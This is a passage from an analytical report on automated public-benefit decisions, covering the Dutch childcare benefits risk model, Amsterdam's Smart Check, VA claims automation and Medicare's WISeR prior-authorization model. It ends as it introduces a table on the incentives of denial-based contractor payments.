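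The ministry's analysis found that single people, people with low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were overrepresented among those the model selected. *Overzicht van de analyse op de uitkomsten van het risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* reports that 23% of the childcare benefit recipients the model selected had a partner, compared with 86% of all recipients. Some of the overrepresentation may reflect the benefit itself, which is largest for people with low incomes, but the ministry conceded that it could not rule out bias in the model.

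### What officials knew about a flagged file

The model sent the highest-scoring files to officials, who checked them against the legal requirements and made any decision to stop a benefit. The number of files depended on how many the officials could handle that month. The officials did not know an application's score or why the model had selected it.

Hiding the score may have reduced automation bias, since officials could not defer to a 0.95 they never saw. But they still knew that the file had come to them for a check, and they had no indication of what might be wrong with it. Some asked for a few documents, while others demanded complete evidence covering a longer period. When the office later tested a replacement, it told officials the reason for each selection so that they could look for a specific mistake and explain the check to the applicant.

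Dienst Toeslagen (2024), in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*, examined whether officials had treated files selected by the model more harshly than others. The benefits agency compared 1,200 of these files with 1,200 from other checks, and two outside professors validated the design. The comparison was better for childcare benefit, where the office had also checked applications simply because they involved large sums.

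In both childcare groups, officials often failed to remind parents who had not fully answered a request for documents, but they sent reminders more often to those the model had selected. They reminded 71 of 221 such parents in the model's group and 14 of 197 in the comparison group. However, they also marked more of the model's group for manual checks of every future change, 233 of 600 applicants compared with 186 of 600. The agency concluded that there was no sign that officials treated applicants more harshly after the model selected them.

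This is decent evidence that the harshness was ordinary office practice and not a reaction to the algorithm. But the study has a serious limit. The agency chose equal numbers of files with each outcome, such as a stopped or reduced benefit, so the study cannot show whether files the model selected ended in cuts more often. The agency also did not reassess whether any decision was right. In a letter published by 1848.nl, the government accepts that the effect of automated selection on officials' decisions still needs research.

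### From a missing document to full repayment

When the model flagged a new applicant's file, the applicant had to wait for the first payment, sometimes for several months. Parents already receiving the benefit kept their old amount but did not get a requested increase until the check was over. During the check, an official asked for proof of working hours, daycare costs and the parent's own contribution.

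The law required the office to send a request and then a reminder, and allowed it to stop the benefit only after the reminder's deadline had passed. In some of its procedures, the office stopped the benefit when it sent the reminder. The ministry also acknowledged that the office wrongly corrected benefits when parents did not send documents or when its own staff failed to record them properly. As in Michigan, documents that officials lost could be held against the people who had sent them.

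Until October 2019 the office applied the law strictly. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (December 8, 2021) describes how officials could treat a whole application as unjustified if some information was missing or a parent had failed to pay a small part of the required contribution. Suppose a parent received €10,000 in benefit, owed the daycare €1,000 and could prove payment of only €900. A proportionate rule might reduce the benefit by a tenth, but under the strict reading the parent would have to repay all €10,000.

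Dienst Toeslagen's *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* (2024) gives the results of these manual reviews for 2014 to 2019. The risk classification model selected 26,054 childcare files, belonging to 20,022 people, for officials to review. Officials stopped the benefit in 39% of these files, lowered it in 24%, left it unchanged in 30% and raised it in 7%. The average benefit was €9,971 before the review and fell by €4,488. In 4,742 files the reduction exceeded €10,000.

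Parents who could not repay at once could ask for a repayment plan that matched their income. The office refused if it had labeled them as having acted with intent or gross negligence. Officials often applied this label without enough evidence, or too readily when the debt exceeded a certain amount, so parents could be refused a plan because their debt was large. Some families fell below the subsistence level. The tax authority also sometimes declined to take part in voluntary debt restructuring for people with the label. Of the 20,022 parents, 2,023 received the label at some point after their check, although the agency's data do not show that the check caused it.

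Few people challenged the decisions. About 6% of the childcare checks led to objections, and only 206 cases went on to appeal. In the agency's later sample of 600 childcare files from the model, 67 applicants had objected or asked for a revision, and 46 of them succeeded. As with the appeals in Michigan, this success rate cannot represent all decisions, but it should have prompted the office to look for a common cause.

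The courts did not correct this either, and upheld the strict reading for years. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of an inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, concluded that administrative courts knew about the devastating results and ignored them. The inquiry also blamed lawmakers for poor legislation and for limiting access to justice. Budget rules required agencies to justify fraud work by the money it recovered, which encouraged them to look for fraud even where there was none.

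### Harm from the separate fraud hunts

The office had other ways to pick people for checks. A special team searched for organizers of benefit fraud, often by investigating daycare providers. Once the team suspected a provider, the office could order manual checks of the parents who used it. An honest parent could therefore come under suspicion because of their daycare provider, regardless of the model's score.

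Officials also used nationality to look for fraud. In July 2013 an official ordered a monthly count of applicants by nationality to spot unusual activity. After some fraud tips, staff requested the nationalities of applicants, and in two cases they asked for all applicants with a particular nationality. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens judged this use of nationality discriminatory as well. It could not establish how often the monthly count had run, because the employee concerned had deleted the queries.

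The two systems were partly connected. In December 2021 the ministry told parliament that the team's investigations had not used the model, but it had to correct this four months later. An internal screening team had added risk scores to fraud tips, and investigators could receive those scores. The accounting firm PwC then traced the scores, and the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2023) summarizes PwC's findings. In three preliminary investigations, the scores were part of the reason the office opened a full investigation. In another case, the office investigated 41 people and stopped at least one benefit for 15 of them.

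The office also used the scores to help choose 107 addresses for joint inspections with other public bodies, and it chose 56 of them solely because of the score. An inspection could go ahead only if at least two participating organizations had selected the address. PwC found changes to benefits at 11 of the 107. It found no sign that the office had given the scores to outside bodies, and the office had refused such requests. The parliamentary inquiry concluded more broadly that government bodies made the harm worse by sharing unlawfully processed data and unsubstantiated risk scores. PwC's finding concerns only this model, and PwC's history of internal sharing is incomplete because nobody had logged the occasional requests.

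By early 2024, the government had recognized 4,451 of the 20,022 parents in the model's childcare files as victims of the scandal. They are a minority of the tens of thousands whom Amnesty describes. The figure is a poor measure of harm from the model because it leaves out 2013, and some of these parents may have suffered because of a different check in a different year.

These families' losses also should not be attributed to the model alone because, although it did much to determine which parents were selected, the law and office practice determined what happened to them afterward. With a perfectly fair model, officials would still have checked as many files as they had time for, under the same strict rules. The burden would have fallen more evenly, but many families would still have lost everything over a small fault. If officials had applied a proportionate rule, a biased model would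 mostly have caused delays and unequal scrutiny, which are real harms but seldom bankrupt anyone.

### Equal error rates, unequal inspections

Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 63% of the childcare files that the model sent them. This does not prove that the model could find errors, because uneven inspections can distort the records a model learns from.

In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 10,000 benefit recipients, and 10% of the applications in each group contain an error. For historical reasons, officials inspect 20% of group A and 5% of group B. They pick people at random within each group and catch every error in the applications they inspect.

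| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with errors | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Inspections | 2,000 | 500 |
| Errors found | 200 | 50 |
| Errors found per 100 recipients | 2 | 0.5 |
| Errors found per 100 inspections | 10 | 10 |

Group A accounts for 80% of the known errors, although its members make no more mistakes than anyone else. If the agency divides its next 2,500 inspections in proportion to the errors it found, group A again gets 2,000 inspections and group B gets 500. The next year's findings will be the same and will seem to confirm the policy. If the agency instead sends every inspector to the group with more known errors, it will find 250 errors in group A and none in group B.

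The agency can avoid this mistake by counting errors per inspection, which shows that the groups are equal. A model trained on inspected files, both correct and incorrect, could learn the same thing. Toeslagen trained its model mainly on such files and added some it had chosen at random, so the simplest version of the feedback problem may not apply to the Dutch case.

The problem could have returned in two other ways. When the office built the model in 2013, it took examples of risky applications from the forerunner of its fraud register. If, for example, 80% of those came from group A because officials had investigated that group more, while the examples of correct applications came equally from both groups, group A would look four times as risky as group B in the training data.

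The second way is harder to detect. Officials' conclusions became training examples, and some were wrong. Suppose that 10% of the people in each group made real errors, and that 20% of the honest people in group A cannot produce their documents in time, perhaps because they struggle with official Dutch, compared with 5% in group B. If officials record every such case as an error, 100 inspections will yield 28 recorded errors in group A and between 14 and 15 in group B. Random inspections would not help, because officials would make the same mistakes in those files. The institution's strict reading of the law could therefore have created a technical fault in the model.

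The nationality indicator lost influence over the years, which is some evidence against a runaway loop. If the model had simply reinforced its initial link between nationality and risk, the indicator should have gained influence. The ministry attributes the decline to the growing number of correct applications from non-Dutch people in the training data. However, other indicators may have taken over part of the nationality indicator's role, since the ministry also acknowledges that a new indicator could make an older one redundant.

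Welfare scores elsewhere have raised similar concerns. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, reconstructed a fraud score from Rotterdam. Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023) reports that the score counted limited Dutch against people, and even a social worker's impression that they were shy, which was entered into the model as data. In 2024, Amnesty warned of excessive monitoring and discrimination by Danish fraud algorithms, according to Fortune's *Denmark's renowned safety net turns into a political battleground* (2024).

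### Six years of warnings and a long repair

The deputy national ombudsman questioned the nationality indicator in 2013, the year the model started. After hearing the benefits office's explanation, the deputy accepted that the rules were not discriminatory by design but said they could be in practice. In 2017 the national ombudsman called the office's approach to parents disproportionately harsh. That July the tax authority told the data protection authority that it did not use nationality to pick applicants for extra checks. Nearly two years later, the head of the benefits office admitted that the tax authority's answers had been wrong or incomplete.

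The office kept using the model despite this. It evaluated the model's technical performance and financial yield during those years but, by the ministry's account, did not think enough about the results as a whole. It stopped running the model in November 2019 because it needed the staff for a growing backlog of objections and complaints. Managers formally abandoned the model in July 2020 because it failed to meet data protection rules. The model had used the nationality indicator for childcare benefit for more than five years before analysts removed it, and they did so because it no longer predicted errors, not because it was unlawful.

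Compensation is still unfinished in December 2026. The government had completed almost all full assessments of parents' cases before the year began, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), and has moved on to additional damages. The foundation SGH, one of the main routes to these damages, handles about 300 applications a month. To make every eligible victim an offer by the end of 2027, it would need to handle at least 675 a month, as Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports. In October the responsible minister announced measures to speed up the work and repeated that the target was under pressure (1848.nl's *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026)).

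Some of the harm is hard to measure in money. The government has decided for now not to reassess the files of all the children removed from their families, despite an earlier promise, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026). A court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent in a ruling published on November 25. On December 3, three members of parliament asked the government about the ruling (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026). A national commission on discrimination warns in its *Voortgangsrapportage principes voor profilering* (Staatscommissie, 2026) that repairing the harm from profiling can cost billions, and that officials often profile the same groups repeatedly.

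### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam set out in 2021 to show that a city could use AI to detect welfare fraud fairly and effectively. Its model, Smart Check, screened applications for social assistance. According to the city's entry in the national algorithm register, the system used 15 data points and historical data to identify applications likely to need further investigation. An enforcement department employee then examined the flagged applications. *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a futurist's newsletter, identifies the model as an explainable boosting machine. Such models add up a separate contribution from each feature, so a person can see what raised a score.

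Before using the model on real applicants, the city tested it for bias on characteristics such as age, country of birth and nationality. An early version produced biased results, reportedly against migrants and men, and the city revised it by reweighting the training data. Reweighting changes how much influence each past case has on the model. If investigators had examined one group too often, for instance, developers could reduce the influence of that group's cases.

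After the revision, the city listed equal treatment among the advantages of the new approach and began a pilot with live applications. According to 1619 Education, some biases remained, including one against women. MIT Technology Review reports that the city found the system neither fair nor effective and abandoned the project.

A model can pass a test on old data and fail on new applicants for several reasons. This year's applicants may differ from the people officials investigated in the past, and a correction that balances men and women in one set of files can overshoot in another. Bias estimates for small groups are also unstable. The pilot revealed what the historical test had missed before the city adopted Smart Check as its regular method.

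The public can examine this failure unusually closely. The Pulitzer Center describes how the city responded to a records request by releasing several versions of the algorithm and data on how it had evaluated real applicants. Reporters from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw could then study a model the city had already rejected. Parents in the childcare scandal, by contrast, had to wait until 2021 for the government to explain to parliament how the national model worked.

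Amsterdam could stop mainly because it still had its old process. Caseworkers had decided which applications to investigate before the pilot, and they could continue to do so afterward. The old process also gave the city a basis for comparison. According to the register entry, the city intended to decide at the end of the pilot whether the new way of working was better for its residents, which would have been hard to judge if nobody had been doing the work the old way.

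Toeslagen, the national benefits office, also had other ways to select files, but that was not enough to make it drop its model early. It dropped the model quickly once it wanted the staff elsewhere, and benefits were still paid because the model selected people for checks and did not calculate what they were owed. The office could probably have stopped years earlier. Unlike Amsterdam, it had set no point at which the model had to be shown to work, and its measure of success included the money that checks recovered, so harsh corrections made the model look more successful.

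Abandoning a model also has drawbacks, because caseworkers may have biases of their own and a city rarely tests their choices as thoroughly as Amsterdam tested Smart Check. Smart Check failed the city's test, but the old process might have failed it too. Dienst Toeslagen says it receives too many applications and changes to examine them all by hand, and in late 2024 it was piloting a new selection model for rent benefit. An agency in that position can reject one model fairly easily, but it still needs some way to choose whom to check.

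## Automated benefit decisions at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) built an automated system that can only approve claims, unlike the Australian, Michigan and Dutch systems, which picked out people to accuse or inspect. The VA system handles some applications for Dependency and Indemnity Compensation, a monthly payment to the spouse, children or parents of someone who died because of military service. The department's Office of Inspector General (VA OIG), an independent watchdog inside the agency, audited the system in *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (April 30, 2026).

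The system scans the application and documents such as the death certificate, extracts data from them and applies fixed rules. If the claim passes every rule, the system writes the decision, authorizes the payment and sends the letter, and no employee has to look at it. If the claim fails any rule, it goes to staff in Philadelphia, who gather the evidence and decide the claim by hand. The office that runs survivors' benefits wrote the rules, and the department's programmers turned them into code.

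This design limits the harm an error can do. A misread document might cause the system to pay a survivor too much or too little, or to grant a benefit they aren't entitled to, but it can't cause an automatic refusal, since only a person can deny a claim. Instead, the survivor would wait longer for a decision, which is much milder than the consequence of a missing form under MiDAS.

### Mostly sound grants, defective letters

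The auditors reviewed automated grants from September 2023 through August 2024, and estimated that about 8,100 were within scope. They examined a statistical sample of 160. They chose half from cases involving deaths from high blood pressure, because early tests had suggested a higher risk of error there, and half from cases involving other causes of death. They weighted the results to represent all the grants.

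| Problem | Cases in the sample of 160 | Estimate for all grants |
|---|---|---|
| Decision did not describe the evidence as required | 160 | 8,119 |
| Decision lacked the long explanation then required | 159 | 8,107 |
| Letter did not list favorable findings | 145 | 7,166 |
| Internal code sheet was in the wrong order | 134 | 6,493 |
| Payment was improper | 9 | 418 |

The report mostly uses the lower ends of these estimates. It concludes that at least 8,000 decisions or letters had a legal or procedural deficiency, and that at least 2% of decisions led to improper payments, totaling at least $2.7 million. The central estimates are about 5% and $6.7 million, but they rest on only nine cases. Each sampled case from the larger group represents roughly 90 decisions, so one error more or fewer would have changed the result considerably. The payment errors included benefits for deaths unrelated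 to service, wrong start dates and missing supplements for survivors who needed a caregiver. The auditors also checked 20 decisions from September and October 2025 and found similar errors.

The public radio report *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* (Weston, 2026) misreports these results. The 98% figure is the share of decisions or letters with any deficiency, including an internal sheet with its contents in the wrong order. The evidence supported granting the benefit in most cases, and about 95% of the decisions involved no improper payment, according to the central estimate.

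The missing long explanation hardly matters, since employees who decided claims by hand often skipped it too, and the department dropped the requirement for everyone in March 2025, the month the auditors presented their preliminary findings. Other omissions matter more. Most decisions cited only the death certificate and left out other evidence, such as proof that the claimant had been married to the veteran. Most letters also omitted the favorable findings, which are facts the department has accepted, such as a connection between the death and the veteran's service. These findings bind later officials unless they discover a clear and unmistakable error, so a widow who never receives the list may not know what she can rely on if an official reopens her case.

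The Veterans Benefits Administration, which pays the department's benefits, agreed only in part with the auditors. It said that the automated decisions met all legal requirements and that the letters needed only procedural updates. It argued that the regulations set no minimum number of favorable findings and do not say whether the findings belong in the decision or the letter. That is a weak defense, because the letter's "Findings of Facts" section typically referred survivors to a generic attachment about the legal criteria. The benefits administration also criticized the auditors for concluding that high blood pressure claims were more prone to error, which the auditors had not done. Its own quality staff had agreed with the auditors about the errors they identified.

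### A checklist based on the system's own rules

The department has one quality checklist for decisions made by people and another for automated decisions. Reviewers of a manual decision check whether the employee gathered the right evidence, summarized it completely and reached an appropriate result. For an automated decision, they check mainly whether the system extracted the data correctly, followed its programmed rules and was right to grant the benefit. They do not check whether the letter lists favorable findings or whether the decision describes the evidence properly.

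The benefits administration defended having two checklists by saying that the manual one exists to catch variation between employees, and that software following fixed requirements does not vary. This argument has some merit, since reviewers have little reason to read a thousand letters from the same template, but they do need to read one closely and compare it with the law. The automated checklist largely compared the system's output with the office's own rules, so a decision could pass even if those rules left out something the law required. The software's consistency, which seemed to justify a lighter check, also meant that the evidence was incomplete in all 160 sampled decisions.

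A closer check would have found a fault that, as with Robodebt, someone inside the government had spotted near the start. In April 2020, an analyst at the benefits administration reported that automated decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. The office closed the report the same month without taking action, on the grounds that the letter would mention the application. The auditors confirmed similar errors as late as November 2025, more than five and a half years after the analyst's report.

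The department planned to move to a new platform in April 2026 and finish correcting the decisions and letters by the end of October. On July 8, VA OIG closed its recommendation about the checklist, but it lists the one about fixing the automation as still open.

### End-to-end automation and Congress

The PACT Act of 2022 extended benefits to veterans exposed to burn pits and other toxic hazards. It also required the department to give Congress a plan for modernizing its benefits computers and to describe how it would incorporate several principles, including that automation "should not be end-to-end" and that employees should continue to make the decisions to approve claims. The department submitted the plan in March 2023 and a supplement in December 2024. According to VA OIG, the department did not disclose in either document that it was granting some death benefits without human involvement.

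The department's lawyers had considered the conflict a week before the law passed. They advised that the principles were aspirational, because the law used the word "should", and that the department only had to describe how it intended to incorporate them. They thought the law did not prevent the department from paying certain survivors automatically. The department added that it had been fully automating grants to another group of survivors since 2014, under a process that Congress had written into law.

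The practice may well be legal, as the lawyers say, and there are good reasons to pay a grieving family quickly when the documents are clear. But Congress could not judge whether an exception was reasonable without knowing that the department was making one. The inspector general does not accuse anyone at VA of deliberately misleading Congress, but the omission resembles the one in the Robodebt proposal, which went to Cabinet with no mention of income averaging.

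### How Automated Decision Support works

Disability compensation is a much larger program, which paid more than $195 billion to over 6.9 million veterans and family members in fiscal year 2025, according to *VA Disability Benefits*, testimony by the Government Accountability Office's chief scientist (Thomas, 2026). The department uses a tool called Automated Decision Support to collect evidence for disability claims, and an employee then decides each claim. This tool is separate from the language model that the department used to review contracts.

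A presentation hosted by the US Special Operations Command lists conditions a claim must meet before the tool will process it. For example, the veteran's service medical records must be in the electronic file, and the department must not have already denied the veteran a claim for the same diagnosis. Employees handle claims that don't meet the conditions. For the rest, the tool retrieves medical and service data from the department's records and the veteran's earlier submissions.

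According to Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026), Margarita Devlin, a senior benefits official, explained the next step to Congress. For a Navy veteran, the tool can check the dates of service and whether the veteran was within 12 nautical miles of certain areas. It then shows the employee which requirements the veteran has met. The War Horse, a newsroom that covers the military, reports that the tool is part of a $485 million contract with IBM and now covers more than 170 diagnostic codes.

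The employee remains responsible for searching the file. VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023), an audit of an early version for high blood pressure claims, notes that the summary sheet carried a warning that the system did not check every source of relevant medical information. The auditors examined two batches of 30 sheets and found deficiencies in 37% of the first and 57% of the second, or about 28 sheets in all. The inaccuracies led to wrong decisions in more than a quarter of the 60 claims, so more than half of the faulty sheets seem to have resulted in a wrong decision, even though a trained employee decided each claim.

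The sample was small, and the tool has changed a great deal since. The department says it made several improvements in response, and The War Horse reports that the inspector general accepted its progress last December.

### The case for automation

MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, reports that the department's average time to process a claim fell from 141.5 days in January 2025 to 80.7 in the spring of 2026. It also reports that accuracy reached 94.02%, the highest 12-month rate in two years, and that the department completed a record 3 million claims in fiscal year 2025. Devlin credited automation with freeing employees from routine work to focus on decisions that need judgment.

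The explanation is plausible. Paul Shute, who used to direct the department's benefits automation, told The War Horse that gathering and making sense of evidence took up about 86% of the time a claim was pending. Cutting that stage in half would shorten the whole process by 43%, which matches the reported improvement. A tool that helps with evidence could therefore bring most of the possible time savings without making any decisions. It may also find a record that a tired employee would miss on page 900 of a file.

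But the department also added more than 10,000 claims processors between 2021 and 2024, and in 2025 it raised mandatory overtime from 20 to 25 hours a month. The Veterans of Foreign Wars, an advocacy group, credited automation, hiring and overtime together in its April testimony (VFW (2026)). Representative Mark Takano argued that the improvement came largely because claims surged after the PACT Act and then declined, as the department had predicted in 2022. None of the reported figures separates the tool's effect from the effects of these other factors.

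In 2020 the Department of Veterans Affairs was promoting an AI classifier for claims as a way to save three to five days per decision. A worker who analyzed 716,000 claims concluded that it slowed them by five days on average and by nine weeks for complicated submissions. Santiago (2026), in *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool*, reports that the department repackaged the tool with the same classifier, then withdrew it in July 2021 and acknowledged that the model probably did not reduce waiting times. The department removed the worker that month. In September 2026 a federal appeals court allowed the worker's whistleblower case to proceed because the allegations were detailed enough, but it did not rule on whether they were true.

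### Two ways to count a correct claim

The 94% accuracy rate is per issue, where an issue is usually one medical condition in a claim. At the April hearing, Representative Tim Kennedy pointed out that the department's rate per claim was 83.31%. The two rates are compatible. If a claim covers three conditions and the department has a 94% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, the chance that the whole claim is right is 0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94, or 83%. With ten conditions, it would be 54%.

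Sandra Flint, another benefits official, said the department had switched to the rate per issue because it gives more detail. The older method counts a claim with nine correct decisions and one mistake as wrong, so the rate per claim gives little information about where employees make mistakes. The newer figure is worth collecting for that reason, but veterans need the whole claim to be correct, which the older rate measures. The department completed 1,418,000 disability claims in fiscal year 2026 through March 22, according to GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*. If Kennedy's figure applied to all of them, about 237,000 would have contained at least one error.

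Switching methods also makes it easy to mistake a change in counting for progress. An agency that reports 83% accuracy per claim one year and 94% per issue the next may not have improved. Using the same measure throughout, The War Horse found that accuracy was close to 97% in the spring of 2022. A department spokesman said it had fallen to 90% by the end of the Biden administration. It has since recovered a little more than half of that loss but is still below the department's 98% target. Some observers blame the fall on the thousands of new employees who needed training. If they are right, those employees' growing experience could explain the recovery just as well as the tool can.

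Any accuracy rate also depends on how well reviewers catch errors. Every month, quality specialists check three to five randomly chosen claims from each rater (the employee who decides a disability claim). The department's published accuracy estimates come from separate national quality reviews. In an older audit of those reviews, VA OIG warned that the department may not be able to monitor its service properly if reviewers miss deficiencies. Automated Decision Support could create a new version of this problem. If the tool leaves a medical record out of its summary, and both the rater and the reviewer rely on that summary, the decision will count as accurate. The department could test for this by having reviewers search the complete file without seeing the summary.

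Derek Debus, a lawyer who represents veterans, thinks successful appeals are a better guide than the department's own reviews. Devlin told Congress that the appeal rate had held steady at about 11%, although the number of appeals had grown. Katz (2026), in *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes*, reports that the number of pending "higher-level reviews", a second look that veterans can request before a formal appeal, has doubled since President Trump took office. That number would rise if the department made more decisions, even at the same error rate, or if it handled the requests slowly. Neither figure measures how many of the original decisions were wrong.

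### Complaints from staff

Employees have described problems that the accuracy rate may not capture. Jason Anderson, a rater who left in May 2025, told The War Horse that the tool was "really hit or miss". It let him process more claims, but he often had to correct it or find what it had missed. Other employees said its mistakes can delay or deny benefits (Hogan, 2026, *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*). When a rater catches an omission and prevents a wrong decision, the tool's error doesn't appear in the accuracy statistics, even though the rater spent time fixing it. These accounts can't establish how common the errors are, but they suggest that the department's accuracy depends partly on people who know how to do the work without the tool.

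At a July hearing covered by FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*, Representative Nikki Budzinski said the VA had lost 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025. She said automation often produced incorrect information and that examiners felt like unpaid software testers. A VA official responded to such concerns by saying that a trained employee decides every disability claim. This offers some protection, but less if each employee has more claims to decide and less time to search each file.

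GAO's testimony at the same hearing drew on earlier work and did not include a test of the tool's accuracy. Thomas reported that the department had not fully implemented 15 of the 43 recommendations GAO had made since 2021 on disability compensation. He also warned that generative AI, which the department is considering for tasks including preliminary decisions on claims, could make errors harder to detect and responsibility harder to assign. The department told The War Horse that it had indefinitely paused a program that would have proposed a disability rating for employees to approve.

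### Errors that people make

Department staff also make mistakes in benefit decisions. VA OIG's *Review of VBA’s Processing of Adverse Actions for Service-Connected Disability Compensation* (2026) examined cases in which staff proposed to reduce or end a veteran's benefits. In 2024 they made at least one error in about 9,300 of 27,100 cases (34%). About 4,000 cases (15%) resulted in improper payments, compared with the central estimate of 5% for automated death claims. The comparison favors the software, which handles only the straightforward claims and passes the rest to people. Still, in some 4,000 cases staff did not give veterans proper notice and a fair chance to respond. The auditors partly blamed the lack of a standard computer-generated letter, so more automation would probably have helped.

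A person can also sign off on a decision without properly reviewing it. VA OIG's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) followed a complaint that an employee in Philadelphia was "blindly" approving hundreds of decisions a day. The employee was approving decisions without the required checks. Critics fear similar approvals from staff who trust a computer too much.

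Some errors have no clear origin. Katz describes a veteran, Paul Rushing, whose denial letter cited a medical opinion that his doctor had never given and conditions he did not have. Rushing concluded that someone had pasted in text from another veteran's letter, though a reader might suspect a language model. At the April hearing, Representative Maxine Dexter submitted a decision that cited Google and contained language that she thought looked AI-generated. Even if she was right, an employee could have used a chatbot independently of Automated Decision Support.

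Records of how employees correct their software would help separate the two kinds of error. Raters complete their decisions in a program that issues warnings and suggests ratings and dates, and they can override it. VA OIG's *Review of VBA’s Process for System Overrides* (2026) estimated that they did so 50,800 times between April and September 2024. About 5,200 of these overrides were unwarranted, so raters were right to overrule the program in about 90% of them. In another 4,700, the rater was right to override but gave an inadequate reason.

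Reviewing overrides could help the department find rules that need fixing, when the override was justified, and employees who need training, when it was not. In 2018 the department made these reviews part of its quality teams' duties. It removed the review procedures in 2019 and the duty in 2020, the year it began phasing in automated death claims. It is now developing a new dashboard for tracking overrides, which it plans to finish by December 31, 2026.

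## Medicare's AI review of treatment requests

The VA's death benefits system could approve a claim by itself but had to leave any refusal to a person. Medicare, the US health insurance program for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, has followed a similar rule in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington since January 2026. Under its Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), software may approve a request for treatment, but a clinician must review every denial. But each state's requests are reviewed by one private company, and Medicare pays that company a share of the money its denials save.

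Traditional Medicare had seldom made doctors ask permission before treating a patient, a requirement known as prior authorization. Prior authorization is common in Medicare Advantage, the version of Medicare that private insurers run. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) calls WISeR one of the largest expansions of prior authorization in traditional Medicare's history.

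### Evidence of overuse and fraud

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, had good reasons to look at some treatments more closely. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, so they earn as much from an unnecessary procedure as from a necessary one. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) cites an estimate that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. It also cites research estimating that treatment by providers who were later prosecuted for fraud or abuse contributed to up to 6,700 premature deaths.

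Some of the 13 services in the program have a history of problems. According to KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, a government inspector general warned of fraud after Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, which doctors use on chronic wounds, rose nearly 700% in two years. An advisory commission had flagged kyphoplasty, a surgery for spinal fractures, as overused. The program also covers steroid injections for back pain and several implanted nerve stimulators. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* reports that CMS had planned to include two more services but postponed them in April.

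CMS says prior authorization has already helped cut Medicare's half-yearly spending on a group of outpatient procedures, from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million four years later. An evaluation of a similar program for routine ambulance rides found no increase in emergency care, hospital stays or deaths. This is decent evidence that Medicare can refuse some services without hurting patients, but those programs paid reviewers differently. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* explains that Medicare pays its regular claims contractors for the cost of their reviews. CMS describes paying a share of the savings as a new approach.

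### From request to decision

A doctor who plans one of the 13 treatments sends the patient's records to the company, which checks them against Medicare's existing coverage rules. CMS expects an answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient, according to its *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026). The software can approve a request that meets the rules without human involvement. In *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), CMS said it hoped this would make most answers fast, because some Medicare Advantage insurers had reported almost instant approvals for services with very clear criteria. Jeremy Friese, who runs Humata Health, the company responsible for Oklahoma, told KFF Health News that 88% of cases in which the clinical data support approval get an "immediate yes"; the other 12% presumably wait for a person to review them.

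After a denial, the doctor can resubmit the request as many times as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician. But Cohere Health's *What Happens After Submission* tells doctors in Texas that before they can formally appeal, they must provide the treatment, bill Medicare and have the claim denied. The doctor must also warn the patient before treatment that Medicare is not expected to pay. If the doctor or patient won't take that financial risk, neither can file a formal appeal.

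Doctors may also treat the patient without asking first. The company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it. If the doctor doesn't send the records within 45 days, Medicare denies the claim.

### What a company earns from a denial

The CMS guide sets the payment for each denial that stands:

payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is the average amount Medicare paid in that state over the previous 12 months when a patient received the treatment. The discount is the share of claims for the treatment that Medicare rejected as medically unnecessary in 2025, so the company earns nothing for savings Medicare would have made anyway. The quality multiplier is 100% for a company with a good score, 95% for one with a middling score and 90% for one that earns less than 60% of the available quality points.

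Suppose the benchmark for a procedure is $10,000 and the discount is 4%, which leaves $9,600. The company receives nothing if it approves the request and a quarter of the $9,600, or $2,400, if it does not. The worst possible quality score would reduce that payment to $2,160.

The company loses its payment for a denial if it approves a resubmission sent within 120 days, or if somebody wins an appeal after Medicare has denied the claim. If the doctor resubmits after 120 days, the request counts as a new case, so approving it does not cancel the payment for the first denial.

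Medicare pays the company only once per patient for a given treatment, and the company must cover the cost of every resubmission. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that these rules discourage wrongful denials. How well they work depends on how many people challenge a denial and how expensive the treatment is.

The table shows how much better or worse off a company would be if it wrongly denied 100 requests than if it approved them all. In this example, each denial costs $100 in clinicians' time, each challenge costs another $200 to handle, and 80% of challenges succeed. The table compares the $10,000 procedure with a $500 injection, for which a denial that stands would earn the company $120.

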